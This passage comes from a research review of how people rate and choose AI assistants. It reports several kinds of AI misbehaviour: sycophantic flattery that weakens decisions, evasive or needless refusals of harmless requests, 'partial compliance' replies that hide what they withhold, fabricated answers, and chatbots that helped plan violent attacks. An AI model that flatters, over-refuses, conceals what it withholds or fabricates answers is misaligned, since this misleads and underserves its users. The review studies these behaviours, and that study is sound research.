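The main trial enrolled 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom, who talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional matters and half discussed government policy. After each conversation they rated the assistant from 0 to 100. In the first session, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per session while those of the distant versions rose by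 0.19. Ratings of helpfulness barely differed between the two at any stage.

Each week participants also rated how sad they felt that their conversations were over, which Kirk and colleagues used as their main measure of attachment. Ratings averaged 6 points higher with the friendly versions. They rose in every group over the month, and somewhat faster with friendlier assistants, mostly in the last week when people were about to lose access. After the month, people who had used a friendly version rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher than those who had used a distant one. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that intention a month later.

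The team also grouped people by how each person's answers changed. Liking and wanting both rose in 45.2% of people and both fell in 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the assistant more without becoming attached. The remaining 23%, who included users of the distant versions, wanted the assistant more while liking it less, which was the pattern that worried the researchers. They estimated that friendliness produced one additional case for every 23 people exposed to it, or about four in a hundred, so most people with this pattern would probably have shown it anyway. Compared with distant assistants discussing policy, friendly assistants discussing emotional topics produced an estimated one additional case for every 11 people.

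The behavioural evidence that participants wanted more conversations is weaker than the survey evidence. People who feel sad when a conversation ends may not go back for another. Participants received £12 an hour and a bonus for each week they completed, so their attendance is weak evidence of what they wanted. The study's one behavioural measure was whether participants who had finished everything else chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the assistant, and 44% did. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as in a separate study where people had a single session, although the researchers had not assigned people to the two studies at random. Overall, the friendly versions did not receive significantly more goodbyes than the distant ones, partly because the most distant version also received many. Participants may also have said goodbye out of politeness, curiosity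 or a wish for a warmer ending.

The friendly assistants also did not improve people's lives in ways the surveys could detect. People felt a little better straight after talking to a friendly version, but over the month the difference in emotional health between the friendly and distant groups was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way, so any benefit or harm was probably very small. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed policy, though they had liked their conversations more at first.

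An annotator who judged these assistants after one conversation would have correctly concluded that users find the friendly ones more engaging, but would have overestimated the difference a month later nearly threefold. The annotator also could not have foreseen the attachment. Participants in this trial felt less understood by the assistant as the weeks passed, whereas those in the three-week advice experiment felt more understood. The trials used different models, topics and questions, and neither shows which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

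### A choice that could take effect

Most of the evidence so far is what people said. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* adds a choice that experimenters sometimes carried out. In March 2026, 1,510 people in the United States each made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30. These included dividing money between a savings account and the stock market, deciding how much to give a stranger, and estimating a tax bill, and real money often depended on the answer. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided right away or first discussed the decision with a chatbot for up to four minutes.

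The chatbot came in two versions. The baseline version imitated ordinary products such as ChatGPT. The more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and in their reasons for it. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2. Participants did not know which model or instructions their chatbot had, but they knew chatbots might differ in conversational style.

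After each chat, participants rated it from 1 to 5 for usefulness and for enjoyment. They then chose whether a future conversation should use the same chatbot or a different one. The researchers gave this choice consequences as follows:

1. They told participants that one of these choices would count for a randomly selected 1% of them.
2. For a selected participant, they used one of the choices to determine the chatbot in that person's last AI conversation.
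3. If the person had asked for the same chatbot, they supplied the same model with the same instructions.
4. If the person had asked for a different one, they changed both the model and the instructions.

The rationale is that participants have nothing to gain from a false answer, since it either has no effect or decides which chatbot they get. The low probability that a choice takes effect also protects the random assignment that makes the groups comparable. If every choice had taken effect, participants' preferences would have determined which chatbot they talked to in the last round.

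The stakes were small, however. With 1,510 participants, the rule selects about 15 people. Each participant made about six of these choices, so each choice had roughly a 1 in 600 chance of counting, and it would only determine the chatbot for a conversation of about three minutes. Answering honestly was still the best option, but participants had little reason to think hard about their answers. The result is also hard to interpret because participants who had the sycophantic version of GPT-4o and chose a "different" chatbot would have got one that was both newer and less flattering, so their choice doesn't show which change they wanted.

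On average, participants asked for the same chatbot 65% of the time. Extra sycophancy lowered that by 1.5 percentage points, usefulness by 0.07 points and enjoyment by 0.03 points. The effect on usefulness is small but statistically significant, while the effect on demand is not, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10. The standard error implies a 95% range for demand from a drop of about 3 percentage points to almost no change. These results are too weak to show that people avoid extra flattery when the choice is real, but they make it unlikely that people seek it out. The experiment could detect other differences in demand, since participants asked to keep GPT-5.2 over 5 percentage points more often than GPT-4o.

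Flattery also made the chatbot less helpful for making decisions. The baseline chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. Talking to it still moved people away from their initial leanings, narrowing the difference between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. On questions with a correct answer, it reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Perhaps the other 38% of its arguments included things people had overlooked. In the more sycophantic version, the supportive share rose to 77% and the moderating effect almost disappeared. This version also reduced errors by less than the baseline did, though that difference was not significant in every analysis.

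Participants felt surer of their decisions after using the more sycophantic version than after using the baseline, yet they rated it less useful. This is encouraging for ratings, because people did not simply reward whatever raised their confidence. But the rating fell by only 0.07 points on a 5-point scale, a drop that would be easy to miss in a company's data and that a slightly more charming style could cancel.

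### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Topic | What the flattering or friendly version competed with | Length of use | Result for that version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* | Quarrels | Disapproval | One reply or conversation | Higher ratings and intention to return |
| Hall and Hart, described by Lee | Relationship problems | A challenging chatbot and an ordinary one | One conversation | Ahead of the challenging one, close to the ordinary one |
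| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Personal advice | Neutral and challenging assistants | 12 conversations, or three short ones before a pick | Higher ratings; 54.6% of picks |
| Kirk and colleagues | Personal matters or policy | More distant versions | 20 conversations | Higher ratings, by a shrinking margin |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Mostly economic decisions | An already agreeable chatbot | Six or seven short conversations | Slightly lower ratings and demand |

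The third column best explains the results. Flattery won clearly against disapproval, challenge and neutrality, roughly drew with an ordinary chatbot, and lost narrowly when added to an already agreeable manner. This pattern would be expected if people want a moderate amount of agreement but no more. Kirk and colleagues observed it directly by varying the amount. People liked the version at +0.5 best, and the version at +1 put some of them off. The researchers placed the typical model released in 2025 at about +0.28 on the same scale, where liking was still increasing.

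If that is right, the experiments answer different commercial questions and do not contradict one another. The experiments on economic decisions address whether to make a typical chatbot more flattering, which brought no gain. The researchers' baseline was fairly typical in its sycophancy, if anything a little high, when compared with 54 other models given the same instructions and opening messages. The advice experiments address whether to make a chatbot neutral, and they suggest that some users would be less satisfied, even though the change might serve them better.

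Differences in the stakes explain much less, although hypothetical bias makes them a plausible explanation. The ratings in the economic experiment also had no consequences, and they already favoured the less flattering version. The possibility that a choice would count therefore cannot have caused the reversal, though it might have affected its size.

The length of the trials doesn't explain the mixed results either. Friendliness kept a third of its advantage after 20 conversations, and the sycophantic assistant stayed ahead through three weeks of advice, while flattery failed to please in economic chats that lasted a few minutes. If flattery appealed at first and wore off with use, the short chats should have favoured it and the longest trials should have turned against it. Repeated use did change the size of the preference.

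The topic is harder to rule out as an explanation. Someone who has fallen out with a sister has a self-image to protect, while someone estimating a stranger's tax bill mainly wants the right number. Before each decision, participants in the economic experiment could also say whether they would rather use an AI conversation on it or save the conversation for a later decision. They were more inclined to use it on complicated questions and questions with a correct answer, and less inclined to use it on moral ones. People who consult an AI for information may well have little use for reassurance.

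Hall and Hart's result is evidence against topic being the whole explanation, because their participants discussed relationship problems that mattered to them and still responded to the ordinary chatbot much as they did to the validating one. Without effect sizes, though, the result doesn't rule out a modest preference for extra validation. No one has yet run the obvious test, which is to give people with a real quarrel both an ordinary chatbot and a more flattering one, and let them keep the one they choose. If most chose the flattering one, that would show that topic matters more than the comparison across experiments suggests.

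### Approving, choosing and benefiting

None of the five projects found people who approved of a flattering assistant but rejected it when their choice could have real consequences. Only the economic experiment offered such a choice, and there approval and choice both fell. In the *Science* experiments, ratings and intentions to return both rose. These results are not evidence that people would reject flattery they approve of, or that they would choose it, because participants only predicted whether they would return.

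The experiment in which people picked among three assistants comes closer to showing a gap between ratings and choices. Perceived usefulness did not distinguish the sycophantic assistant from the others, so a company that asked only about usefulness would have predicted the picks poorly. With the friendly assistants, the gap emerged over time, as ratings of engagement fell while attachment grew. In both cases people were drawn to an assistant more strongly than their judgment of its usefulness would explain, which is the reverse of approving of an assistant but not choosing it.

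There is more evidence of a gap between what attracts people and what benefits them. It is strongest for the imagined quarrels, where flattery made people more inclined to return to the assistant and less willing to repair a relationship that independent readers thought they had damaged. In the two longer trials, people were attracted to the assistant but did not benefit from it, which is a milder problem. Few people would call watching an entertaining film a mistake because it did nothing for their health. The problem would be more serious if other researchers reproduced the slight fall in social satisfaction. In the economic experiment, by contrast, people were a little less keen on the chatbot that helped them less.

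None of these experiments tested whether people would choose to return to the same assistant without being paid. Both longer trials recorded who dropped out, and the flattering and friendly assistants did not keep noticeably more participants than the others. A difference might have appeared if people had been eager to return to them. But participants were paid for each session and offered a bonus for completing the trial, so even those who found their assistant dull had a reason to continue.

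## Refusals and protective rules approved for other people

Flattery mainly affects the person who receives it, whereas a refusal leaves the user without an answer and may protect somebody else. People could therefore sincerely approve of refusals as a rule for everyone and still prefer an assistant that makes an exception for them. The best evidence for this combination of attitudes comes from surveys about self-driving cars. There is much less evidence that people hold it about AI refusals.

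### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) describes six online surveys of Americans. Participants imagined a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone. For example, it could continue into a group of pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger.

In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Their median answer for the most moral way to program such cars was 85, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths). Approval depended on the number of lives at stake. In the second survey, of 451 people, only 23% approved of killing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

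The third survey asked 259 people to imagine themselves in the car, in some cases with a relative. Those who imagined a relative beside them still rated sacrificing the passengers to save pedestrians above the midpoint of the morality scale on average. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would do this was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if 10 or 20 pedestrians died.

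The fourth survey showed the clearest gap between approval and choice. Each of 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They did this three times, to rate how moral each was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars working that way, and how likely they were to buy it. The car that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for purchase. A car that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten scored well on all three, so participants were willing to buy a car that minimised deaths if it would not kill them to do so.

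Most people also opposed making the sacrifice compulsory. In the sixth survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could delay a technology that prevents ordinary crashes, and so cause more deaths than it prevented.

Nobody in these surveys bought a car, and few participants could have had much experience of self-driving ones. The scenarios also left out uncertainty, though a real car would have to estimate who was likely to survive. The conflict was weaker for some people than for others. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), which reviews the figures, notes that people who imagined riding alone still slightly preferred the car that minimised deaths. People can also admire a sacrifice and decline to make it without being inconsistent,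 as when someone thinks it noble to give a kidney to a stranger but keeps both of their own.

An AI refusal resembles the self-sacrificing car when it denies the user something to protect someone else from harm. The user loses far less than the passenger does, but the benefit is also less certain. Survey participants knew that ten people would live, whereas a rater reading a refusal usually can't tell whether it made anyone safer.

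### Trusting oneself more than other people

Raters could also approve of refusals because they think other people need them. In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described the third-person effect, people's tendency to believe that media messages influence others more than themselves. Someone who believes this may support restrictions they consider unnecessary for themselves.

An annotator who reads a request for the largest dose of a painkiller that a person can survive may picture a desperate stranger and approve of a refusal. The same annotator might later worry about having taken two cold remedies together, ask an assistant almost the same question, and be annoyed when it declines. The annotator believes the rule was meant for somebody else, whereas the car buyer is avoiding a sacrifice they think they ought to make. The annotator may be right, since only some people who ask that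 question are in danger, but if most people believe they are more sensible than most others, some of them must be wrong.

Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I see a double-edged sword*, surveyed 1,004 Americans and found that they tended to expect more benefit from ChatGPT for themselves than for others. They also considered themselves more capable than others of using it critically. The survey was about ChatGPT's influence and how to regulate it, so it supports the first step of the argument (that people trust themselves more) but not the second (that this makes them approve of refusals). If the second step is also right, raters should be most lenient towards refusals on subjects that bring a vulnerable or malicious stranger to mind, and no more lenient than users towards refusals of harmless requests, such as converting a recipe to metric.

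### How annotators came to reward evasion

The best-known case of annotators favouring refusals comes from an early Anthropic paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowd workers tried to provoke an assistant into harmful replies, and at each turn they picked the more harmful of two replies. A bare "I can't answer that" was very unlikely to be the more harmful one, so the reward model learned to score it highly. Some versions of the assistant then gave the same exaggerated replies to every remotely sensitive question, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

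Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, add that the assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after an objectionable request. They write that the crowd workers had rewarded evasiveness, but attribute this to the task, which was to judge only how harmful the replies were. A reply got no extra credit for explaining why a request was dangerous and perhaps talking the user out of it. The workers also had no use for the answers, because they had written the requests as attacks. Their judgments are therefore weak evidence that people approve of evasive assistants, even for other people to use.

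Anthropic changed its instructions for tests that compared finished assistants, telling workers to prefer a thoughtful and open reply to an evasive one when both were similarly harmless. Under this instruction, the assistant trained on the old judgments scored worse for harmlessness late in its training, which Bai and colleagues attribute to its growing evasiveness. Anthropic had also switched to a different supplier of workers, so the new wording may not explain the whole change, but it probably explains much of it. If so, the earlier approval of evasion came largely from how the question was worded. A year later, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) reported that another experimental model lost points for harmlessness partly because workers were still penalising evasive replies.

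Anthropic's second change was to replace human judgments of harm in training with those of an AI model, which compared replies according to 16 written principles. People continued to judge helpfulness. The new assistant was almost never evasive and usually explained its objections. When Anthropic trained it for too long, however, it began telling people who had sent hostile requests that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

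### Flat refusals and vague answers

While the crowd workers judged refusals in the role of attackers, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to judge them as users. Each participant sent two requests to each of four chatbots, on topics they had picked from a list. The requests were neutral, but each came with a motive for the participant to adopt. For instance, a participant asking how to make fire without matches might be given the motive of preparing for a camping trip or destroying evidence of a crime.

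The researchers prepared a full answer to every request and four kinds of refusal: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to a safer related subject, and "partial compliance", which offered general information without the details needed to act on it. Participants rated each reply on 7-point scales straight after reading it, giving 3,840 sets of ratings. The table shows how much the ratings for each kind of refusal differed from those for a full answer.

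| Reply | Satisfaction | Intention to return | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −2.98 | −2.36 | +2.85 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −2.19 | −1.45 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.25 | −1.71 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −1.21 | −0.62 | +1.11 |

Partial compliance did less than half the damage of a flat refusal on all four measures, and the researchers recommend it as a way of combining safety with a good experience. But they defined it as a deliberately vague reply that appears cooperative and never discloses that anything is being withheld, so some participants may have disliked it less because they didn't realise it was a refusal. A camper who gets three pleasant paragraphs about friction and dry wood, instead of an open refusal to explain fire-making, may not know to look in a book and may discover the omission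 only when trying to light a fire. Ratings taken immediately after reading can't capture that harm.

The ratings of ethical appropriateness are the most direct measure of whether people approve of refusals. Participants could have said that a refusal was annoying but right, but on average they rated every kind of refusal as less appropriate than a full answer, even when they were playing someone with a malicious motive. For participants in that role, the published regression implies that a flat refusal scored about 1.7 points lower on appropriateness than a full answer.

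Zheng and colleagues also conclude that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with harmless ones, but their design cannot support this. Some participants got full answers to all their harmless requests and refusals to all their malicious ones, and the others got the reverse. No regression can therefore separate the effect of having a malicious motive from the effect of getting the treatment that the motive deserved. Adding up the published coefficients suggests the opposite of their conclusion. Compared with full answers to harmless requests, satisfaction was about 3.9 points lower for flat refusals of harmless requests and 3.3 points lower for flat refusals of malicious ones.

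These participants were acting, and the requests were very mild, such as how vaccines work or what the benefits of a balanced diet are. Refusing to explain a balanced diet protects nobody, even if the person asking intends to write a misleading advertisement. So the experiment is good evidence that people dislike over-refusal, but poor evidence of what they think about refusals of dangerous requests.

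The researchers then gave the same five kinds of reply to five widely used reward models and to GPT-4o acting as a judge. They used their own 45 requests and 440 others that looked more harmful on the surface, each with no motive, a harmless one or a malicious one. The models often ranked partial compliance lowest, although it was the refusal that people minded least. When the motive was malicious, several models ranked a flat refusal first, and on the mild requests most shifted sharply from full answers towards flat or explained refusals. The models also disagreed with one another, and two reward models ranked the full answer first for the harmful-looking requests whatever the motive.

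An assistant trained on such scores would probably learn to refuse in ways that users dislike, but that does not make the scores wrong. A model that ranks a deliberately vague reply last may be penalising it for being incomplete or misleading, as a careful human reader might. Most developers also intend the model to prefer a refusal when the user has announced a malicious purpose. The scores differ from participants' ratings partly because participants judged how well the reply served the person asking, while a reward model's scores may also reflect the interests of other people.

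### Votes, AI judges and abandoned conversations

Visitors to Arena judge answers to requests they typed themselves, and nobody assigns them a motive. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, examined 49,938 votes from the site, each comparing two answers to a single request. A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled answers separated ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morality, from technical ones, which cite limits such as having no access to today's gold price.

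Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4%, while answers that voiced an ethical concern but still helped won 27%. Longer ethical refusals did better than short ones, perhaps because they gave reasons or alternatives.

Voters were slightly more tolerant of ethical refusals when the request was plainly sensitive. These refusals won 11% of comparisons and lost 43% when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the request as potentially harmful, compared with 7% and 55% when it did not. So voters took some account of the reason for refusing, but even on flagged requests they voted against refusals far more often than for them. However, people who visit a comparison site may be unusually fond of testing limits.

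In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, choose between the same pairs of answers as human raters. The AI judges rated refusals more favourably than the humans did.

| Judge | Ethical refusals won | Lost | Tied | Ordinary answers won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena visitors | 8% | 51% | 41% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 46% |
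| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | 50% |

The jump from 8% to 31% overstates the difference, because the AI judges declared far fewer ties and so awarded more wins to every kind of answer. GPT-4o voted against ethical refusals about as often as people did, and differed mainly by giving refusals a win in many cases where people had called a tie. A regression that accounts for answer length and what the competing answer did gives a fairer comparison. In it, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with human voters, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with both human voters and GPT-4o, so GPT-4o was more lenient than people only towards refusals on moral grounds.

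Pasch suggests that the judges favour these refusals because their developers trained them to value caution, though the data cannot confirm this. If developers use such judges in training, an assistant could become more cautious than its users want, even though no person approved of the caution. Both judges are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may differ.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs of real conversations to test whether people leave after a refusal, which votes do not show. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request from one user and answer a nearly identical request from another. Comparing what the two users do next is something like a natural experiment. In 7 of 13 samples with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The largest drop was with the original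 GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect.

Another message from the user is an ambiguous sign of satisfaction. In one of those six samples, the estimate suggested that refusals kept people talking, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users trying the same request again. People may also stop after a good answer because they have what they need. The study did not follow users beyond the conversation, so it does not show whether they returned later.

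Some refusals protect only the user, as when an assistant admits that it doesn't know the answer. People do not seem to appreciate these much either. In the experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with correct answers, but they preferred fabricated answers to refusals. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. A fabricated answer can satisfy a reader who does not know it is false, so this preference might disappear after the reader has relied on the answer.

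### Whether people approve of refusals for others

People who rated refusals as users, or voted on them, mostly disapproved of them. The approval came from AI models and from crowd workers whose task did not include judging helpfulness. In the car surveys, by contrast, the same people praised a rule and then did not want to be subject to it. To test whether refusals follow the same pattern, researchers would have to ask the same people about refusals to strangers and refusals to themselves. No experiment or survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so.

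The closest studies each address only part of the question. Zheng and colleagues asked participants who had just received refusals which kinds of content chatbots should refuse in general, and tolerance varied by category. But they do not report whether the people who favoured strict rules also disliked the refusals they had received. A separate project, covered in PsyPost's *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, found that people's expectations for themselves differed from their expectations for others. However, it examined the use of AI to help write messages, and its data came from 2021 and 2022, before such tools were common.

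Researchers could adapt the design of the fourth car survey. Participants would divide points among a strict, a moderate and a permissive assistant, first according to how responsibly each behaves, then according to which one strangers should have, and finally according to which one they want themselves. For the next week, they would put their own questions to the assistant they had chosen. If most people gave the strict assistant to strangers and took the permissive one themselves, they might be shirking a burden they think everyone should share, or they might believe they are safer than the average user. Asking them how likely they and other people were to misuse an answer would help distinguish these explanations.

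### People whom the user's choice ignores

Even if people rejected refusals for themselves, developers might still be right to refuse. A man planning an attack may be delighted with an assistant that helps him, but his intended victims have no say in which assistant he uses. Android Authority's *Only one major AI chatbot actively pushed back on violent attack planning* describes a test in which eight of ten major chatbots were willing to help with such plans in simulated conversations. A company that looked only at ratings and returning users would count that help as a success. Pasch likewise argues that refusals can be legitimate even when they are unpopular, for instance where children use the service.

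This defence depends on the harm that a refusal prevents, which neither users' annoyance nor raters' approval measures. It also covers fewer refusals than developers might like. In the Arena data, 70% of ethical refusals responded to requests that the moderation tool had not flagged, often for things like light-hearted jokes or cheating in video games. The tool will have missed some dangerous requests, but refusing a joke rarely prevents harm.

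Refusals can also serve third parties who have no good claim to protection. According to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, researchers posing as a user in Australia found that models were much less likely to criticise the authorities in countries that restrict such criticism, such as China and Saudi Arabia, than the authorities in Japan or the United Kingdom. A demonstrator in Brisbane who wants a leaflet protesting against a foreign government is breaking no Australian law, and a refusal benefits that government.

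A justified refusal may still fail if the user can get the answer elsewhere. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena votes to model how people choose between assistants when some refuse more than others. They found that proprietary models gave better answers but refused more, which allowed weaker open models to compete for risky requests. An attacker who switches to one of these open models gets worse help, which gives his victims some protection, though less than the refusal seemed to offer. Requiring every model to follow the same refusal policy would remove the incentive to switch, but they estimate that this could also further concentrate the market in favour of proprietary models.

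## Records of ratings from real conversations

In the experiments on flattery, researchers decided how the assistant would behave. Records of ratings from ordinary conversations lack that control, so they are weaker evidence of what caused a rating. But they cover far more requests, and in most of them people chose what to talk about. Researchers can also use them to check whether people reward the qualities they say they care about.

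### Stated priorities and actual scores

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced PRISM, the most detailed public record of this kind. In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI. They rated from 0 to 100 how important it was that answers be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then held up to seven conversations each, some on any subject they liked and others about their values or a controversial issue. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the model whose answer scored highest.

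Under that last rule, a participant who gave careless opening scores might spend the next few messages with a model they disliked. The stakes were low, however, because the conversations averaged only 3.4 turns.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of the opening answers, written by 21 models and scored by 1,396 participants. Some people score everything generously and some requests are easier to answer well, so the researchers compared each score with that person's average for all the answers to the same message. Scores of 90, 70, 60 and 40, for example, average 65, so they became +25, +5, −5 and −25. The researchers then estimated how strongly each of 12 features of the text was associated with a higher score, allowing for which model had written the answer and where it appeared on the screen.

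The table shows six of the features. Each change in score is for an increase of one standard deviation in the feature, which is roughly how much answers to the same message typically differed.

| Feature of the answer | Change in score | Matching survey item and its average importance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | +5.56 | None |
| Similarity in meaning to the request | +3.69 | Helpful and relevant: 89.6 |
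| Lists and headings | +1.93 | None |
| Freedom from defects, such as breaking off mid-sentence | +1.58 | Well written and coherent: 86.8 |
| Phrases of caution | +0.05 | Safe: 80.5 |
| Phrases of refusal, or disclaimers about being an AI | −2.14 | None |

Participants could care about safety, as they said they did, and still reward length. If most answers were safe, safety would seldom decide which one they preferred. They rated the answers they had liked best at 85.1 out of 100 for safety, higher than for any of the other six qualities in the survey, so they may have seen few unsafe answers to mark down.

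Scoring longer answers higher may also be more reasonable than it sounds. The models were told to keep their answers under 50 words, and the median answer had 57. In an answer that short, one more sentence may well contain the fact the person wanted. Participants tended to see longer answers as more factual and covering more viewpoints. The result may not apply to current assistants, whose answers often run to several paragraphs. Even within PRISM, the effect of length fell to 1.84 points later in conversations, when people compared two answers from the same model.

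The 12 features, the model's identity and the position on the screen together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. The rest must come from things the analysis did not measure, such as whether the answer was correct, and from people scoring inconsistently.

### How to measure what people value

Averages can't show whether individuals follow their own priorities when they give scores. If they do, safety should affect the scores of a participant who ranks it first more than the scores of one who ranks creativity first. Chen and colleagues tested this for seven qualities, and the result depended on how they measured each quality.

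The simplest method used a feature of the text to represent each quality, such as the number of cautious phrases for safety or the variety of vocabulary for creativity. On this measure, people's priorities made almost no difference to their scores. When a person ranked a quality one standard deviation higher among their priorities, the matching feature affected their scores by 0.08 points more, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

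Chen and colleagues also used another method, based on participants' ratings of their favourite opening answer in each conversation for each of the seven qualities. They used the ratings from half the participants to work out how safe, creative or factual each model seemed to other people. They then tested whether participants in the other half gave higher scores to models that seemed strong on the qualities they had ranked highly. These participants did give such models higher scores, and the equivalent figure was 0.93 points.

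Neither number is a correlation, and 0.93 points is a small effect on a 100-point scale. But a researcher using only the text features would have concluded that people do not reward what they say they value. The features were poor substitutes for the qualities. For example, the number of cautious phrases had almost no relation to how safe participants thought an answer was. A recipe for lentil soup is safe without a warning, so someone who values safety but ignores warnings may be consistent.

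The models' reputations for the seven qualities were very similar, so the effect could simply reflect people seeing good models as good at everything. Chen and colleagues tested this by pairing each priority with the models' reputation for a different quality, such as safety with creativity, and the effect disappeared, averaging −0.06. When they removed each model's general reputation from the data, a smaller effect of 0.29 points remained. Differences in reliability are harder to rule out. A reputation averages many people's opinions, so it is a more reliable measure than a count of phrases, which may account for some of the contrast. The researchers also added the full comparison of measures after writing their analysis plan. Part of the apparent gap between priorities and ratings is therefore due to measurement, but the study doesn't establish how much.

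Participants' comments were a better guide to the length they preferred than the survey, which had not asked about length. In written feedback, at least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers' rules for detecting such requests missed about four in five. Participants who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. Their ranking of the seven survey qualities did not predict that difference. A company deciding how long its answers should be would learn more by asking people about length than about general values.

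Asking raters to explain their choices would be less useful for this purpose. PRISM participants rated how much each quality influenced their choice, and these ratings closely matched the qualities they perceived in the answer but had little relation to its length or formatting. A rater may sincerely say they chose an answer because it was informative, without noticing that its length helped make it seem informative.

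People also differed in how much they rewarded length. If their preferences follow a bell curve, the published estimates imply that about one participant in eleven would favour shorter answers, other things being equal. But with a median of six conversations per person, Chen and colleagues could not reliably identify them. A model that used everyone's pooled ratings correctly predicted which of two answers a person preferred 65.8% of the time. Adding the person's written feedback, the most useful information about the individual, raised that by only 0.13 percentage points.

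### The same people two years later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original participants in September 2025. The share who used AI language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, but participants' stated wishes had changed much less. When they were shown the descriptions of a good assistant that they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences.

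The researchers had used the PRISM ratings to train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. One learned from everyone's ratings together, and the other could also adapt to each person's own ratings. Participants talked to both of these, the original model, and a version given a written description of the participant, without knowing which was which. They picked their favourite of four answers to the same opening message.

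| Version | Share of first picks |
| --- | --- |
| Trained on ratings, adapted to the individual | 31.8% |
| Trained on everybody's ratings | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% |

Ratings from 2023 predicted what the same people would prefer two years later, though most of the improvement came from the pooled ratings. Some of the improvement was again due to length, because the trained versions wrote longer opening answers and every extra 100 characters raised the odds of being picked by 57%. After the researchers adjusted for length, the individually adapted version kept an advantage over the original, but the other trained version's advantage shrank considerably.

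Training on the ratings also made the model more sycophantic. An AI grader scored the trained versions half a point higher for sycophancy on a 10-point scale, and 0.63 points higher for behaving like a friend. Participants seemed to like the sycophancy. Among conversations of similar length, each extra point of it went with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. Specific, tailored content went with a larger increase of 4.88 points. The researchers did not vary sycophancy separately from the model's other habits, so this is weaker evidence that people like it than the experiments on quarrels and personal advice.

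For the same conversations, PRISM-X participants also rated each of the four models, ranked them, and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, though no money changed hands. Kirk and colleagues found that ratings and prices agreed on the favourite model in 72.3% of cases. These opinions agreed with behaviour only 30–39% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from picking a model at random.

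The behaviour in question was which model people wrote to first after seeing the opening answers, and how much they wrote to each. Neither is a good sign of which assistant someone would keep. A person may write more to a model because it has misunderstood them, and participants were told to talk to every model long enough to form an opinion.

The model that a participant rated highest was also the one they ranked first in only 68.8% of cases, although they gave both judgments at the end of the same set of conversations. Researchers who compare ratings with later choices should therefore expect a good deal of disagreement between the two, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

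### Thumbs-up for worrying conversations

PRISM participants talked to AI because a study paid them to. For Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, the material was 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude for their own purposes during a week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, looked for conversations that might leave people worse at running their own lives. They distinguished three risks:

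- In *reality distortion*, the assistant encourages false beliefs, for example by confirming that a user is the target of a conspiracy.
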